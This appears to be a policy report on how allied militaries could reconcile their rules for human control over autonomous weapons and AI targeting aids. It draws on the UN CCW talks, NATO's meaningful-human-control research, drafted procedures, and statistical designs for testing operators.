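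The threat from Russia may be part of the explanation, since four of the six NATO members that share a land border with Russia did not endorse the text, though the other two, Finland and Norway, did. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Several people at the summit blamed tension between the United States and Europe. The passage on human involvement is probably not why the United States did not endorse the text, because it is close to the American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". A drafter should not assume that an ally that did not endorse the text has looser rules than one that did.

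### A binding common minimum

A state that ignores these principles breaks no law. Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots want a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others. They argue that governments should act before the weapons become entrenched in military practice. A binding rule would also help allies because a new minister or an unpublished memo could not change it overnight, and each ally would still be free to be stricter.

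Governments have been working on such a rule under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN-backed treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. In early September 2026, a group of government experts ended three years of work by agreeing on elements of a possible instrument. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, includes the chair's summary. The elements describe what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, affirm that its use requires control and human judgment, and list measures for exercising that control and judgment.

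The experts spent much of their time on the human's role. The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), an earlier draft, used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". By September the phrase was "control and human judgment". Israel had argued that the old word order could suggest continuous human control while a weapon operates. Norway was very sceptical of the change and considered the old wording a major concession already. Both statements are in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of one afternoon of the talks.

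According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final text also left out references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. NATO's principles cover three of those four qualities, so a coalition that copied the UN elements would adopt a text that covers less on these points than NATO's members have already promised one another.

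In November the convention's review conference gave the experts another two years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate" in the mandate. The experts are due to recommend in 2028 whether the instrument should be legally binding, according to Anews. Allies that want the UN to set a binding minimum may therefore wait years and still not get one.

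#### Where the allies split

The allies disagreed about the instrument's legal force and the human's role. The table draws on the UN transcripts and, for the American position on legal force, on IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*.

| Ally | Instrument it favoured | View of human control |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | Non-binding guidelines, drafted over five years | Direct or indirect, including steps taken before use |
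| **Turkey** | A non-binding framework | No constant direct control, and no new legal standard |
| **United Kingdom** | A next step with broad support | Human judgment, put into effect through limits on the system and its use |
| **Japan** | Rules that can win consensus | Judgment case by case, with control putting it into effect |
| **France** | Negotiations, if others would agree | Judgment case by case |
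| **Norway** | Negotiations aimed at binding rules | People must be able to act on a new judgment if circumstances change |

IBTimes UK reports that Germany and Italy were among at least fifty countries that wanted a strict timetable for negotiating binding rules. Belgium went further and was the only NATO member among the seven countries that formally proposed starting negotiations, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. Exactly half of NATO's members, including France, Germany, Italy and Spain, had joined Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), which declared that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft. The United States, Britain, Canada and Turkey had not joined it.

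The division over binding rules is therefore partly between Europe and North America, but Turkey doesn't fit this pattern. A United Nations transcript shows that it agreed to the experts' report only after recording a long list of reservations. The theory of honour cultures predicts that Turks would be reluctant to use highly automated systems, yet their government resisted new limits on them. Commercial interest is a simpler explanation than culture, since Turkey exports armed drones and, in its statement, also defended industrial activity and asked that nothing in the report require states to share source code.

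The positions on human control are closer together. Even Norway, one of the strongest supporters of binding rules, did not ask for constant direct control. Its disagreement with Singapore is especially relevant to the invented drone case. Singapore's delegate objected to wording that would require people to be able to act on their judgment throughout a weapon's operation, arguing that air defence threats can arrive within seconds, too fast for a person to intervene meaningfully. Norway's delegate replied that the wording requires only that a person be able to apply a fresh judgment to the system when the law calls for one.

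B's zone could meet Norway's test if the operator has a realistic chance of stopping the battery when a helicopter appears. A minimum like Norway's would allow both A's rule and B's. A's operator would approve seven drones individually, and B's operator could use the zone for the other thirteen. A's government would still have to decide whether to share a battery that fires without individual approval.

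#### Can a smaller group go first?

The main objection to a binding minimum is that it may be weak or lack important members. Under a consensus rule, any party can block wording it dislikes. Without that rule, states can write a stricter treaty, but the countries with the most advanced weapons may not join. Singapore's delegate told the preparatory meeting that a treaty without those countries would hardly be effective.

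Supporters can answer that the effect on a coalition may still be considerable. More than a hundred states, including Britain, France and Germany, have joined the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, but the United States has not. The convention lets its members fight alongside countries that use these weapons, as long as the members do not use them or expressly request their use when they alone control the choice of munitions. European allies could accept a minimum standard for autonomous weapons with a similar clause and remain in a coalition with American forces.

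Most UN members already support starting this work. Anews reports that 163 states voted in October for a General Assembly committee's resolution calling for negotiations. But a government gives up little by voting for talks, and even a binding promise may not last if the threat grows. Lithuania left the cluster munitions convention in March 2025, citing the danger from Russia.

### The lead nation's rule

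NATO already puts one country in charge of each multinational force in the Baltic states: Germany in Lithuania, Canada in Latvia and Britain in Estonia. If each force followed its lead country's rule on oversight, the crew of a shared battery would have one procedure to learn and one commander to ask, and would know before a drone attack which rule applied.

The contributor to The Cove believes Australian commanders already follow their partner's standard in practice. If so, a written lead-nation rule would at least let their government see that standard, ask lawyers about it and decide whether to accept it.

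It has a serious legal weakness, because a government that puts its troops under another country's commander remains responsible for their conduct under its own law. If B leads and A's operator uses the zone, A's courts may treat B's rule as irrelevant. The rule would also change from place to place. A Danish unit that moved from Latvia to Estonia would switch from a Canadian standard to a British one, perhaps while using the same equipment. Voters might object too, since the United States is the most likely leader of a large coalition and many Europeans now regard it as unreliable.

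Allies can protect themselves with national caveats, as they did in Afghanistan. A's caveat might allow its operators to approve targets only one at a time. The crew could still engage all twenty drones, with A's operator approving seven individually and B's using the zone for the rest. But someone would have to program A's caveat into the system in advance, so that the battery never fires at one of A's seven before A's operator has approved it.

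### Declared thresholds, with the strictest by default

Oktenli proposes that each ally declare its authority threshold in machine-readable form before a coalition fields a shared autonomous system. The system would apply the strictest declared threshold by default and log which threshold it used. Allies would also rehearse disagreements over thresholds in their exercises.

The proposal responds to the danger that a shared system might attack under one ally's looser rule and commit the whole alliance to the consequences. A cautious ally would then learn that it had taken part in a strike its own rules forbade. Oktenli distinguishes this danger from the usual fear that rival powers will misread each other. Applying the strictest threshold prevents such a strike, provided every ally has declared its threshold correctly.

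If $P_i$ is the set of attacks that ally *i* permits, the system may carry out only those in every ally's set:

$$P = P_1 \cap P_2 \cap \dots \cap P_n$$

Adding an ally to the coalition can make *P* smaller but never larger. In the drone case, six drones get through, and some of B's soldiers may die because of a rule that B's government never accepted. With thirty allies, the most cautious member on each point would set the rule for everyone. The coalition could reduce this problem by counting only the allies whose people or equipment take part in the engagement, but that would not help B, because A's operator is part of the crew.

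The best reply is that the strictest threshold is only a default, and allies can agree on exceptions before they need them. Requiring declarations might also reduce the disagreement. A's ministry may have written "a person must approve each target" while thinking of strikes on people. If it had to enter a separate setting for each kind of target, it might keep individual approval for people and crewed aircraft and accept a zone for drones. The American directive already gives machines more latitude against objects than against people, so A would not be the first to make this distinction.

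Other difficulties are practical. Programmers can't turn "appropriate levels of human judgment" or "context-appropriate human involvement" into a setting until a government decides what these phrases require in each situation, and governments may prefer to keep them ambiguous. A list of thresholds would also be useful to an enemy. An enemy who knew that A's threshold applied and that two operators were on duty would know to send at least fifteen drones.

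It can also be unclear which rule is strictest. Suppose a third ally requires two people to approve any zone but doesn't require anyone to approve individual targets. Its rule is stricter than A's in one way and looser in another. The system could apply both rules, but the crew might then need more people or time than either government planned for.

Logging is useful whichever threshold applies, because it would show investigators which rule the system had followed, but it would not settle who is responsible for a mistake. Oktenli names three candidates: the state whose weapon fired, the state whose sensors found the target, and the commander whose network settings fixed the threshold. The allies would still need to agree in advance which of the three is responsible.

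### An agreement for each mission

Allies already agree on rules of engagement for particular operations, and could settle the human's role in the same way. A mission agreement can take account of the actual enemy, equipment and surroundings. A general guideline has to cover both a zone over open sea and one over a city, where the danger to civilians is much greater.

The UN talks produced useful material for such an agreement. The measures discussed in September included limits on the types of target and on an operation's area, duration and scale. Norway, Nigeria and the International Committee of the Red Cross also wanted to mention the number of engagements. Once a cap on engagements was reached, a person would have to authorise any more. Norway's delegate called this a very practical way to keep results in line with what the commander intended.

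A and B could use all of these limits. They might agree that operators will approve each engagement separately in attacks of up to fourteen drones. Against a larger attack, the zone would open over the sea for 60 seconds and allow up to twenty engagements, only against uncrewed aircraft. B's operator would switch it on, and either operator could stop it.

The allies could also approve the attackers as a group. The chair of the UN talks stated for the record that a "specific group of targets" means one determined by the people planning or carrying out an attack, such as a particular formation, and not a category within which the weapon picks its own targets. The American directive makes much the same distinction for tank formations. If A accepted it here, an operator could identify the twenty drones on the screen as one formation and approve them together, perhaps in little more than 8 seconds.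 Unlike in B's zone, a person would still have chosen the specific drones to attack. The allies would need to specify in the agreement what happens if the drones scatter or another aircraft joins them.

If allies negotiate a guideline shortly before a mission, governments may need weeks to agree, and an enemy might attack on the first night. The ally that supplies most of the aircraft and interceptors can also press the others to accept its terms. Crews that have practised one rule for years would have to switch to another when they already have much else to learn.

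Allies can prepare most of a mission agreement in peacetime and leave only the area, dates and limits blank. They would also need a standing rule for attacks that come before anyone has filled in the blanks. That rule would have to take one of the other forms, so mission agreements can supplement a general guideline but not replace it.

### Which form suits which difference

The right choice for A and B depends on why A requires individual approval. If a statute or court ruling requires it, neither A's operator nor a foreign commander can waive it. Declaring thresholds suits this case because everyone can see A's limit and the system can be set to stay within it. A mission agreement could then have B's people and launchers run the zone, if A's law allows A to take part in such an operation. Common principles would not resolve the conflict, and a lead-nation rule could force A's operator to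 choose between disobeying a commander and breaking the law at home. If A's rule is only ministerial policy, its government can grant an exception for drones, probably most easily through a mission agreement.

To keep public support, governments need a guideline they can explain. Voters can understand a promise that a person will approve every attack on people, but they will never see the settings of an air-defence battery. The surveys suggest that allied publics are least comfortable with machines that kill unaided, so a binding minimum on that point would probably be easy to defend at home. Writing a detailed rule about drones into a treaty would be riskier, because opinion on particular weapons is unsettled. Such a rule would fit better in a mission agreement that a parliament can debate and later change, although a government may not want the debate to reveal its limits to an enemy.

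No form of agreement changes operators' habits by itself. Suppose A's operator has learned to approve whatever the battery recommends. Requiring individual approval would then produce seven quick button presses and hardly more judgment than B's zone, and with two operators on duty it would also let six drones through. An operator who distrusts the battery might spend 15 seconds on each drone and approve only four, yet both operators would be following A's threshold.

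If two allies differ only in habit and their laws permit the same procedure, the lead nation's rule has the strongest case. A mixed crew could practise one procedure until nationality made little difference to how its members used the system. The lead role would have to go to a nation with a good procedure, though, since the American army's own drills taught Patriot crews to rely too much on automation.

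Most coalitions will have all three kinds of difference, so they will probably need more than one form of guideline. They could reasonably use NATO's principles as the common vocabulary, have each country declare its threshold for each type of target, and apply the strictest threshold unless a mission agreement sets a different one. A would then have a default it considers safe, and B could use an exception to avoid losing soldiers because of that default. This works only if A and B agree on the exception before the drones arrive or, failing that, give the battery enough operators.

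## Writing, training for and testing the procedures

Once allies have agreed whose threshold applies, they still have to write procedures that a crew can follow. An operator with a recommendation on the screen and a commander waiting needs to know who speaks first, how long each person has and who can stop the attack. A phrase such as "appropriate levels of human judgment" doesn't specify any of this. After writing the procedures, the allies need to test whether people from each country follow them, and whether following them catches any errors.

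### NATO's report on meaningful human control

NATO's main research on this subject is *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*, which its Science and Technology Organization released on 14 January 2026. A research group called HFM-330 spent about four years on the work. Nordic Defence Sector reports that the group found broad agreement that armed forces need meaningful human control, but differing views on what that involves in practice. In the group's view, such control depends on people, equipment and organisations together, and needs attention throughout a system's life.

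The report classifies control by who exercises it (one person or several), when (in real time or beforehand) and how (directly or indirectly). When the twenty drones attack, ally A's operator exercises control in real time by approving each target, while ally B's commander exercises most of it beforehand by defining the zone. Both count as control in this scheme, so the allies can describe their approaches in the same terms without choosing between them.

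The NATO group offers 17 methods but no universal solution. The methods cover technical design, situational awareness and organisational training, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*. A "holistic bowtie model" shows how they interact. Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024), several of whom belonged to the group, explain the model in *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*. It puts meaningful human control at the centre of a map that links one person and one machine to organisations, societies and the global environment.

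The map is useful because a failure at one level can undo good work at another. For example, if a unit mocks anyone who presses its battery's stop button, operators may hesitate to use it, and an engineer who checks only that the button works would miss the problem.

Flemisch and colleagues also distinguish effective control from meaningful control, which must serve social and ethical ends as well. A police officer's control of a dog should do so, but a drug dealer can control an attack dog very effectively without serving those ends. Likewise, a crew that hits everything it aims at has effective control of its weapon, even if nobody has checked what the targets are.

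Neither news account of the NATO report mentions cultural differences between nations, though the model's societal level is an obvious place for them. Boardman and McNeish, of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, draw on the group's work in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, but the only culture they discuss is organisational. They want organisations in which people accept responsibility and report mistakes and any loss of control. The 15 group members they thank worked in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Germany, France, Sweden and Australia. The theory of dignity, face and honour cultures would put most of these countries in the same category, so the group was poorly placed to notice habits its members shared.

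### From a phrase to a requirement

Boardman and McNeish describe control using six dimensions that an earlier NATO team developed. HFM-330 turned these into draft requirements with bracketed placeholders. For example, a system must provide "[sufficient time]" for a trained person to understand the situation, decide and act. Each project has to replace the placeholders with something it can measure.

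Allies who agree on the sentence may disagree about what goes in the brackets. The table shows how a coalition might fill them for the tool that advised the Australian commander. The requirements and numbers are invented.

| Dimension | A requirement that the allies could test |
|---|---|
| **Freedom of choice** | Rejecting or delaying a strike takes no more steps than approving it |
| **Ability to affect the system** | Either ally can limit the area, time and types of target |
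| **Time** | Nine in ten trained officers finish every check before the deadline |
| **Understanding of the situation** | Officers can say who else is near the target and how recent that information is |
| **Understanding of the system** | Officers can say which model made the recommendation and what its score refers to |
| **Ability to predict** | Officers correctly foresee the tool's response in eight of ten practice scenarios |

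The commander in that case probably had too little time and too little knowledge of the target to meet this standard. Boardman and McNeish use the term "nominal human control" for cases where people are present mainly to satisfy a policy and have little or no real influence.

The draft requirements also rely on an "appropriately trained" human without specifying the training. One ally might take this to mean a week on a simulator and another an online course.

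People may be unable to control a system during an attack because an enemy is jamming communications, a missile is arriving too fast, or one person has too many systems to watch. Boardman and McNeish conclude that in such cases people may have to exercise control in advance, by limiting where, when and how the system acts and by setting conditions for aborting. A mixed team should therefore rehearse setting these limits as well as using the stop button.

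Procedures also go out of date when someone retrains the model. The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a guide that drew on 49 specialists from around the world, recommends deciding early how long a system may run before people must review or retest it. It also warns governments against relying only on test results from vendors or allies. A model that learned mainly from one region's data may not work in another region.

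This advice is awkward for a coalition that shares a tool partly to save money. As a reasonable compromise, the supplier could share its test cases, and each ally could repeat a sample of them and add cases from places where its own forces expect to fight.

The article in The Cove suggests organising procedures in a matrix by stage of targeting, urgency and what the AI does. A matrix with five stages, three levels of urgency and three roles for the AI would have 45 cells. A crew would struggle to memorise 45 separate procedures, so most would have to share the same core steps. Two allies could start by writing procedures for the few cells in which their officers will work together.

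### Five procedures and ninety seconds

The same contributor drafted five example procedures for units to adapt. The article includes little about rank. It has units specify the rank and role of a second approver, and it ends with the reminder "You can say no." That is good advice, but a procedure shouldn't depend on a captain having the courage to refuse a colonel from another country.

In the spoken confidence report, the operator states the recommendation, its score, the name of the model and any warning about its data in one utterance. The commander acknowledges each item by name before authorising the strike. This should catch a misread score, a mix-up between two targets or an unexpected change of model. It can't catch a score that is itself wrong, because the operator and commander can relay a wrong score accurately.

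The spoken report's four items don't include the operator's own opinion, so differences in rank could still keep an operator from voicing doubts. An operator who noticed something odd would have to interrupt the script to mention it, perhaps in a second language. Adding a fifth item, the best reason to think the recommendation is wrong, would make voicing doubt part of the job. For urgent strikes, the contributor would shorten the exchange and keep the four items as a checklist for the commander to sign, which could give the operator even less chance to object.

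The data-bias flag marks a recommendation if the training data came from a partner or an unknown source, or if the model has had a recent update. The flag should catch models being used in conditions they weren't built for. A flagged strike can still go ahead, but with more documentation and a different trigger for review.

In a coalition, a "partner-provided" flag might appear on nearly every recommendation, and officers would soon stop noticing it. A junior officer may also hesitate to flag the lead nation's model, because that would mean questioning an ally's work and creating paperwork for the officer's own commander. Software could avoid both problems by raising the flag automatically and showing the specific reason, such as "no training images from this region". Anyone who wanted to remove the flag would have to explain why.

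A second approver should catch one person's slip, or one person's automation bias. The contributor would require one when the risk to civilians passes a set level or when a partner supplied the recommendation. How much this helps depends on whether the second person really checks. Suppose each approver misses one wrong recommendation in ten. If they check independently, both miss it only once in a hundred. But if the second approver goes along with a senior colleague half the time without checking, the pair's miss rate is

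$$0.1 \times (0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.1) = 0.055$$

or 5.5 in a hundred. If the second approver always goes along, the rate returns to ten in a hundred and the team has lost time for nothing. The simplest safeguard is for both people to enter an answer before either sees the other's, or for the junior one to speak first.

The legal adviser's script has five questions:

1. Has the team verified the target independently of the AI?
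2. Is the strike proportionate, given the estimate of civilian harm?
3. Where did the recommendation's data come from, and which flags apply?
4. Do Australian rules of engagement permit the strike, whatever the partner's standard?
5. What would the commander ask with ten more seconds?

These five questions should catch a strike that is unlawful or that only the partner's rules allow. The last is the cleverest, because it is worded as if the commander has a doubt, so a more junior lawyer is allowed to ask about it. But the lawyer has only thirty seconds, or six per question. The partner's lawyer, on the other radio, may hold a higher rank and may already have said yes. The Australian lawyer should therefore answer before hearing the partner's view, and the team should treat an unanswered question as a no.

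A review after each strike records the model, its confidence, the evidence that people checked and any data flag. Headquarters can then look across reviews for errors that nobody could see in a single case. If a model gives a hundred targets a score of 0.94, about 94 of them should prove to be correctly identified. A review run by the officer who authorised the strike would probably find less, because subordinates would have to criticise that officer in person. Someone from outside the unit should lead the review and hear from the most junior people first. The reviewer should also look at some recommendations that officers rejected, so that the unit can learn how often it turns down good advice.

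Fitting all this into ninety seconds is difficult. If the spoken report takes 15 seconds, the lawyer 30 and the second approver another 30, the commander has 15 left to think or to question the partner's intelligence staff. But in the Australian case, the headquarters had been working on its seven targets since the previous shift. The lawyer could have settled the questions about data and rules of engagement hours earlier, leaving only what might have changed to check in the final ninety seconds. The AutoPractices Project also recommends "tactical patience", or deliberately slowing the pace, which is often possible when the target is a building.

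### Adapting to each nation or training to one standard

A coalition could give each nation its own version of the screen and the course, or train everyone to meet the same measured standard.

Several findings favour adaptation. In the email experiment, Japanese participants kept more of the AI's text when its style suited them. South Korean and Taiwanese airline pilots trusted written rules more than British pilots did, so an officer with similar attitudes might challenge a superior more readily if a written procedure required it. The AutoPractices Project recommends that training take account of trainees' educational and cultural backgrounds and familiarity with digital tools. *Towards Improved Pathways for Human–Machine Teaming in Command and Control* (2026), from NATO's centre for command and control (C2COE), lists cultural adaptation among the essentials of good teamwork with machines,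 alongside knowledge of the system, trust and training.

None of this shows that national versions reduce errors. A course based on national trust scores could easily teach the wrong lesson, since the Turkish students reported the least trust in automation but checked its advice the least.

Using different screen designs is risky for a multinational crew. In *Human Oversight in AI-Driven Defence*, Scherrenburg describes command systems in which a full set of green signals can trigger an action without human input. If green meant "ready to fire" on one ally's screen and "cleared to fire" on another's, an officer who took over a foreign colleague's seat could easily start an attack that nobody had approved.

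It is probably better to set one standard and let each nation train to it in its own way. Each could teach in its own language, with its own examples, for as long as its people need. The colours, alarms and stop controls would be the same for everyone. The standard could still vary by task. Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass (2024) argue in *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* that human control can vary with the setting and with the competence of the people and machines available. Identifying a drone over the sea and judging a strike in a city should have different pass marks, but the pass mark for each task should be the same in every nation.

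The standard has to cover wrong advice accepted, right advice rejected and time taken. If it covered only wrong advice accepted, an operator could pass by rejecting everything. The test also needs enough questions that weak operators are unlikely to pass by luck. If it includes ten pieces of wrong advice and operators pass by accepting no more than one, an operator who accepts wrong advice 20% of the time would pass about 38% of the time. With thirty pieces of wrong advice and no more than three accepted, that operator would pass only about 12% of the time, while one who accepts 5% would pass about 94% of the time.

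A common standard can still be unfair. If American staff write every scenario in English, the test may partly measure how fast people read English. Each ally should write some of the scenarios, and the coalition should try them in every working language before anyone's posting depends on test results.

### Testing whether two nations' operators differ

NATO STO's summary of a symposium on information warfare called for robust ways to measure meaningful human control. A coalition could start with an experiment on its own operators.

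The study would recruit people from several units in each of two nations, matched by job and experience. Each person would judge a case, see the AI's advice and then give a final answer. Some of the advice would be wrong in ways a careful operator could notice. Everyone would see the same cases in random order, and the researchers would count how often people accepted wrong advice and how often they rejected correct advice.

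Suppose the coalition wants to be able to detect a difference between one nation that accepts wrong advice 9% of the time and another that accepts it 5% of the time. If every trial were independent, the number needed from each nation would be

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.09\times0.91+0.05\times0.95)}{(0.09-0.05)^2} \approx 635$$

The 1.96 comes from choosing 5% significance, so if the nations really behaved alike, the test would wrongly find a difference one time in twenty. The 0.84 comes from choosing 80% power, so if the true rates were 9% and 5%, the test would detect the difference four times in five. The rest of the numerator measures how much yes-or-no results vary by chance. The denominator is the square of the gap, so a gap half as wide needs roughly four times as many trials. Detecting a gap as large as the one between the West Point cadets and the civilians (about 8% against 18%)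 would take only about 175 trials.

The trials aren't independent, however, because each person does several. Someone who accepts one piece of bad advice is more likely to accept another, so the tenth answer from the same person adds less information than the first answer from someone new. Statisticians measure this with a within-person correlation, which is 0 if a person's answers are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. With ten trials each and a correlation of 0.1, the number of trials has to grow by a factor of

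$$1 + (10-1)\times 0.1 = 1.9$$

Multiplying 635 by 1.9 gives just over 1,206 trials. At ten per person, that means 121 people from each nation and 1,210 trials.

Giving each person more trials reduces the number of people needed, but only up to a point. With fifty trials each, the coalition would need 75 people per nation, and with an unlimited number it would still need 64. A small ally may not have that many qualified operators. With thirty people per nation doing ten trials each, the test could reliably detect only a much larger difference, such as 5% versus 14%.

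Only trials with wrong advice count towards these totals. If one recommendation in five is wrong, each person must complete fifty trials to see ten wrong recommendations. Making half of the advice wrong would save time, but people would quickly learn to distrust a tool that they might rely on in a real operation. The researchers also need several units from each nation, because comparing one Dutch battalion with one German battalion can't separate the effects of nationality from those of each battalion's habits. If colleagues in a unit tend to make the same mistakes, the test will need even more people.

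The same experiment could test whether operators are reluctant to contradict a superior. In half of the rounds, chosen at random, a senior officer would endorse the AI's recommendation before the operator gave a final answer. If operators accepted wrong advice much more often in those rounds, they would be deferring to the officer as well as the AI. It would take many more trials to find out whether this effect differs between nations than whether it exists.

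#### Which results should change the guideline

The allies should agree on limits for operators' errors before they see any data, or each will be tempted to explain away an embarrassing result. For example, they could agree that operators in every nation should accept no more than 10% of wrong advice, and set a similar limit for rejecting correct advice.

| Result | What the allies should do |
|---|---|
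| The nations differ, but both clearly meet the standard | Leave the guideline alone and retrain any individuals who fall short |
| One nation misses the standard | Look for a cause in its training, language or equipment, and add a second approver until a retest |
| Both nations miss it | Change the tool, the procedure or the time allowed |
| Errors rise when a senior officer speaks first | Require junior staff to answer first, in every nation |
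| The result is too uncertain to tell | Test more people and keep the extra safeguards meanwhile |

A statistically significant difference is therefore not enough to justify a change. Suppose the experiment found rates of 9% and 5%. The 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about 1 to 7 percentage points, so the nations probably differ. But the first nation's rate could be from about 7% to 11%, so the allies couldn't yet be sure that it meets the 10% limit. They should test more of its operators before changing the guideline or declaring it safe.

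The opposite mistake is to treat "no significant difference" as proof that two nations behave alike, when a small test may have missed a real difference. Large coalitions also need to allow for false alarms. Ten allies make 45 pairs, so at 5% significance about two pairs would appear to differ even if all ten behaved identically. Comparing each ally with the standard avoids most of these false alarms and is less likely to start an argument about national character.

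### Signs that the procedure has failed

A team can follow every step of a procedure and still stop thinking, a point the contributor to The Cove makes about Lavender, the Israeli targeting system. Israeli personnel reportedly approved its recommendations after about twenty seconds and treated them as equivalent to human analysis. Israel's military disputes the reporting and says its systems assist human analysts without replacing them. Whichever account is right, a headquarters can measure how long its own officers take to approve a recommendation, and should worry if complicated cases take no longer than simple ones.

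Near-universal approval is another warning sign, but it doesn't prove failure, because officers should approve nearly everything if the tool is nearly always right. To interpret the approval rate, reviewers need an independent estimate of the tool's accuracy. Suppose officers approved 398 of 400 recommendations, and later checks show that 20 of the 400 (5%) were wrong. The officers rejected only two, so they approved at least 18 wrong ones. A second approver who never disagrees with the first should be checked the same way, preferably with some errors planted during an exercise.

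Overrides can go missing from the records. An officer who distrusts the tool might make the decision over the radio, or enter a target by hand so that the AI's advice never appears in the log. The team would then appear to agree with its software, and the engineers would never hear about the errors its officers had found. Comparing the tool's log with the radio and weapon records would expose some of these cases. The AutoPractices Project suggests an equivalent of an aircraft's "black box", which would also record the viewpoints of the people involved. Officers will probably use it more honestly if reporting an override doesn't count against them. A sudden fall in reported overrides after a new commander arrives may mean that people have stopped speaking up.

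Two nations can also complete the same form in different ways. An officer from one might tick "target verified" after looking at fresh drone footage, while an officer from the other might tick it after rereading the AI's summary. Both forms would pass an audit. To find such differences, the coalition could give reviewers from each country the same twenty recorded decisions, with the forms removed, and ask which ones they would accept as verified. If the reviewers disagree on many of them, the allies should rewrite the box to name the evidence it requires, such as "a person has viewed images less than ten minutes old", and repeat the exercise.
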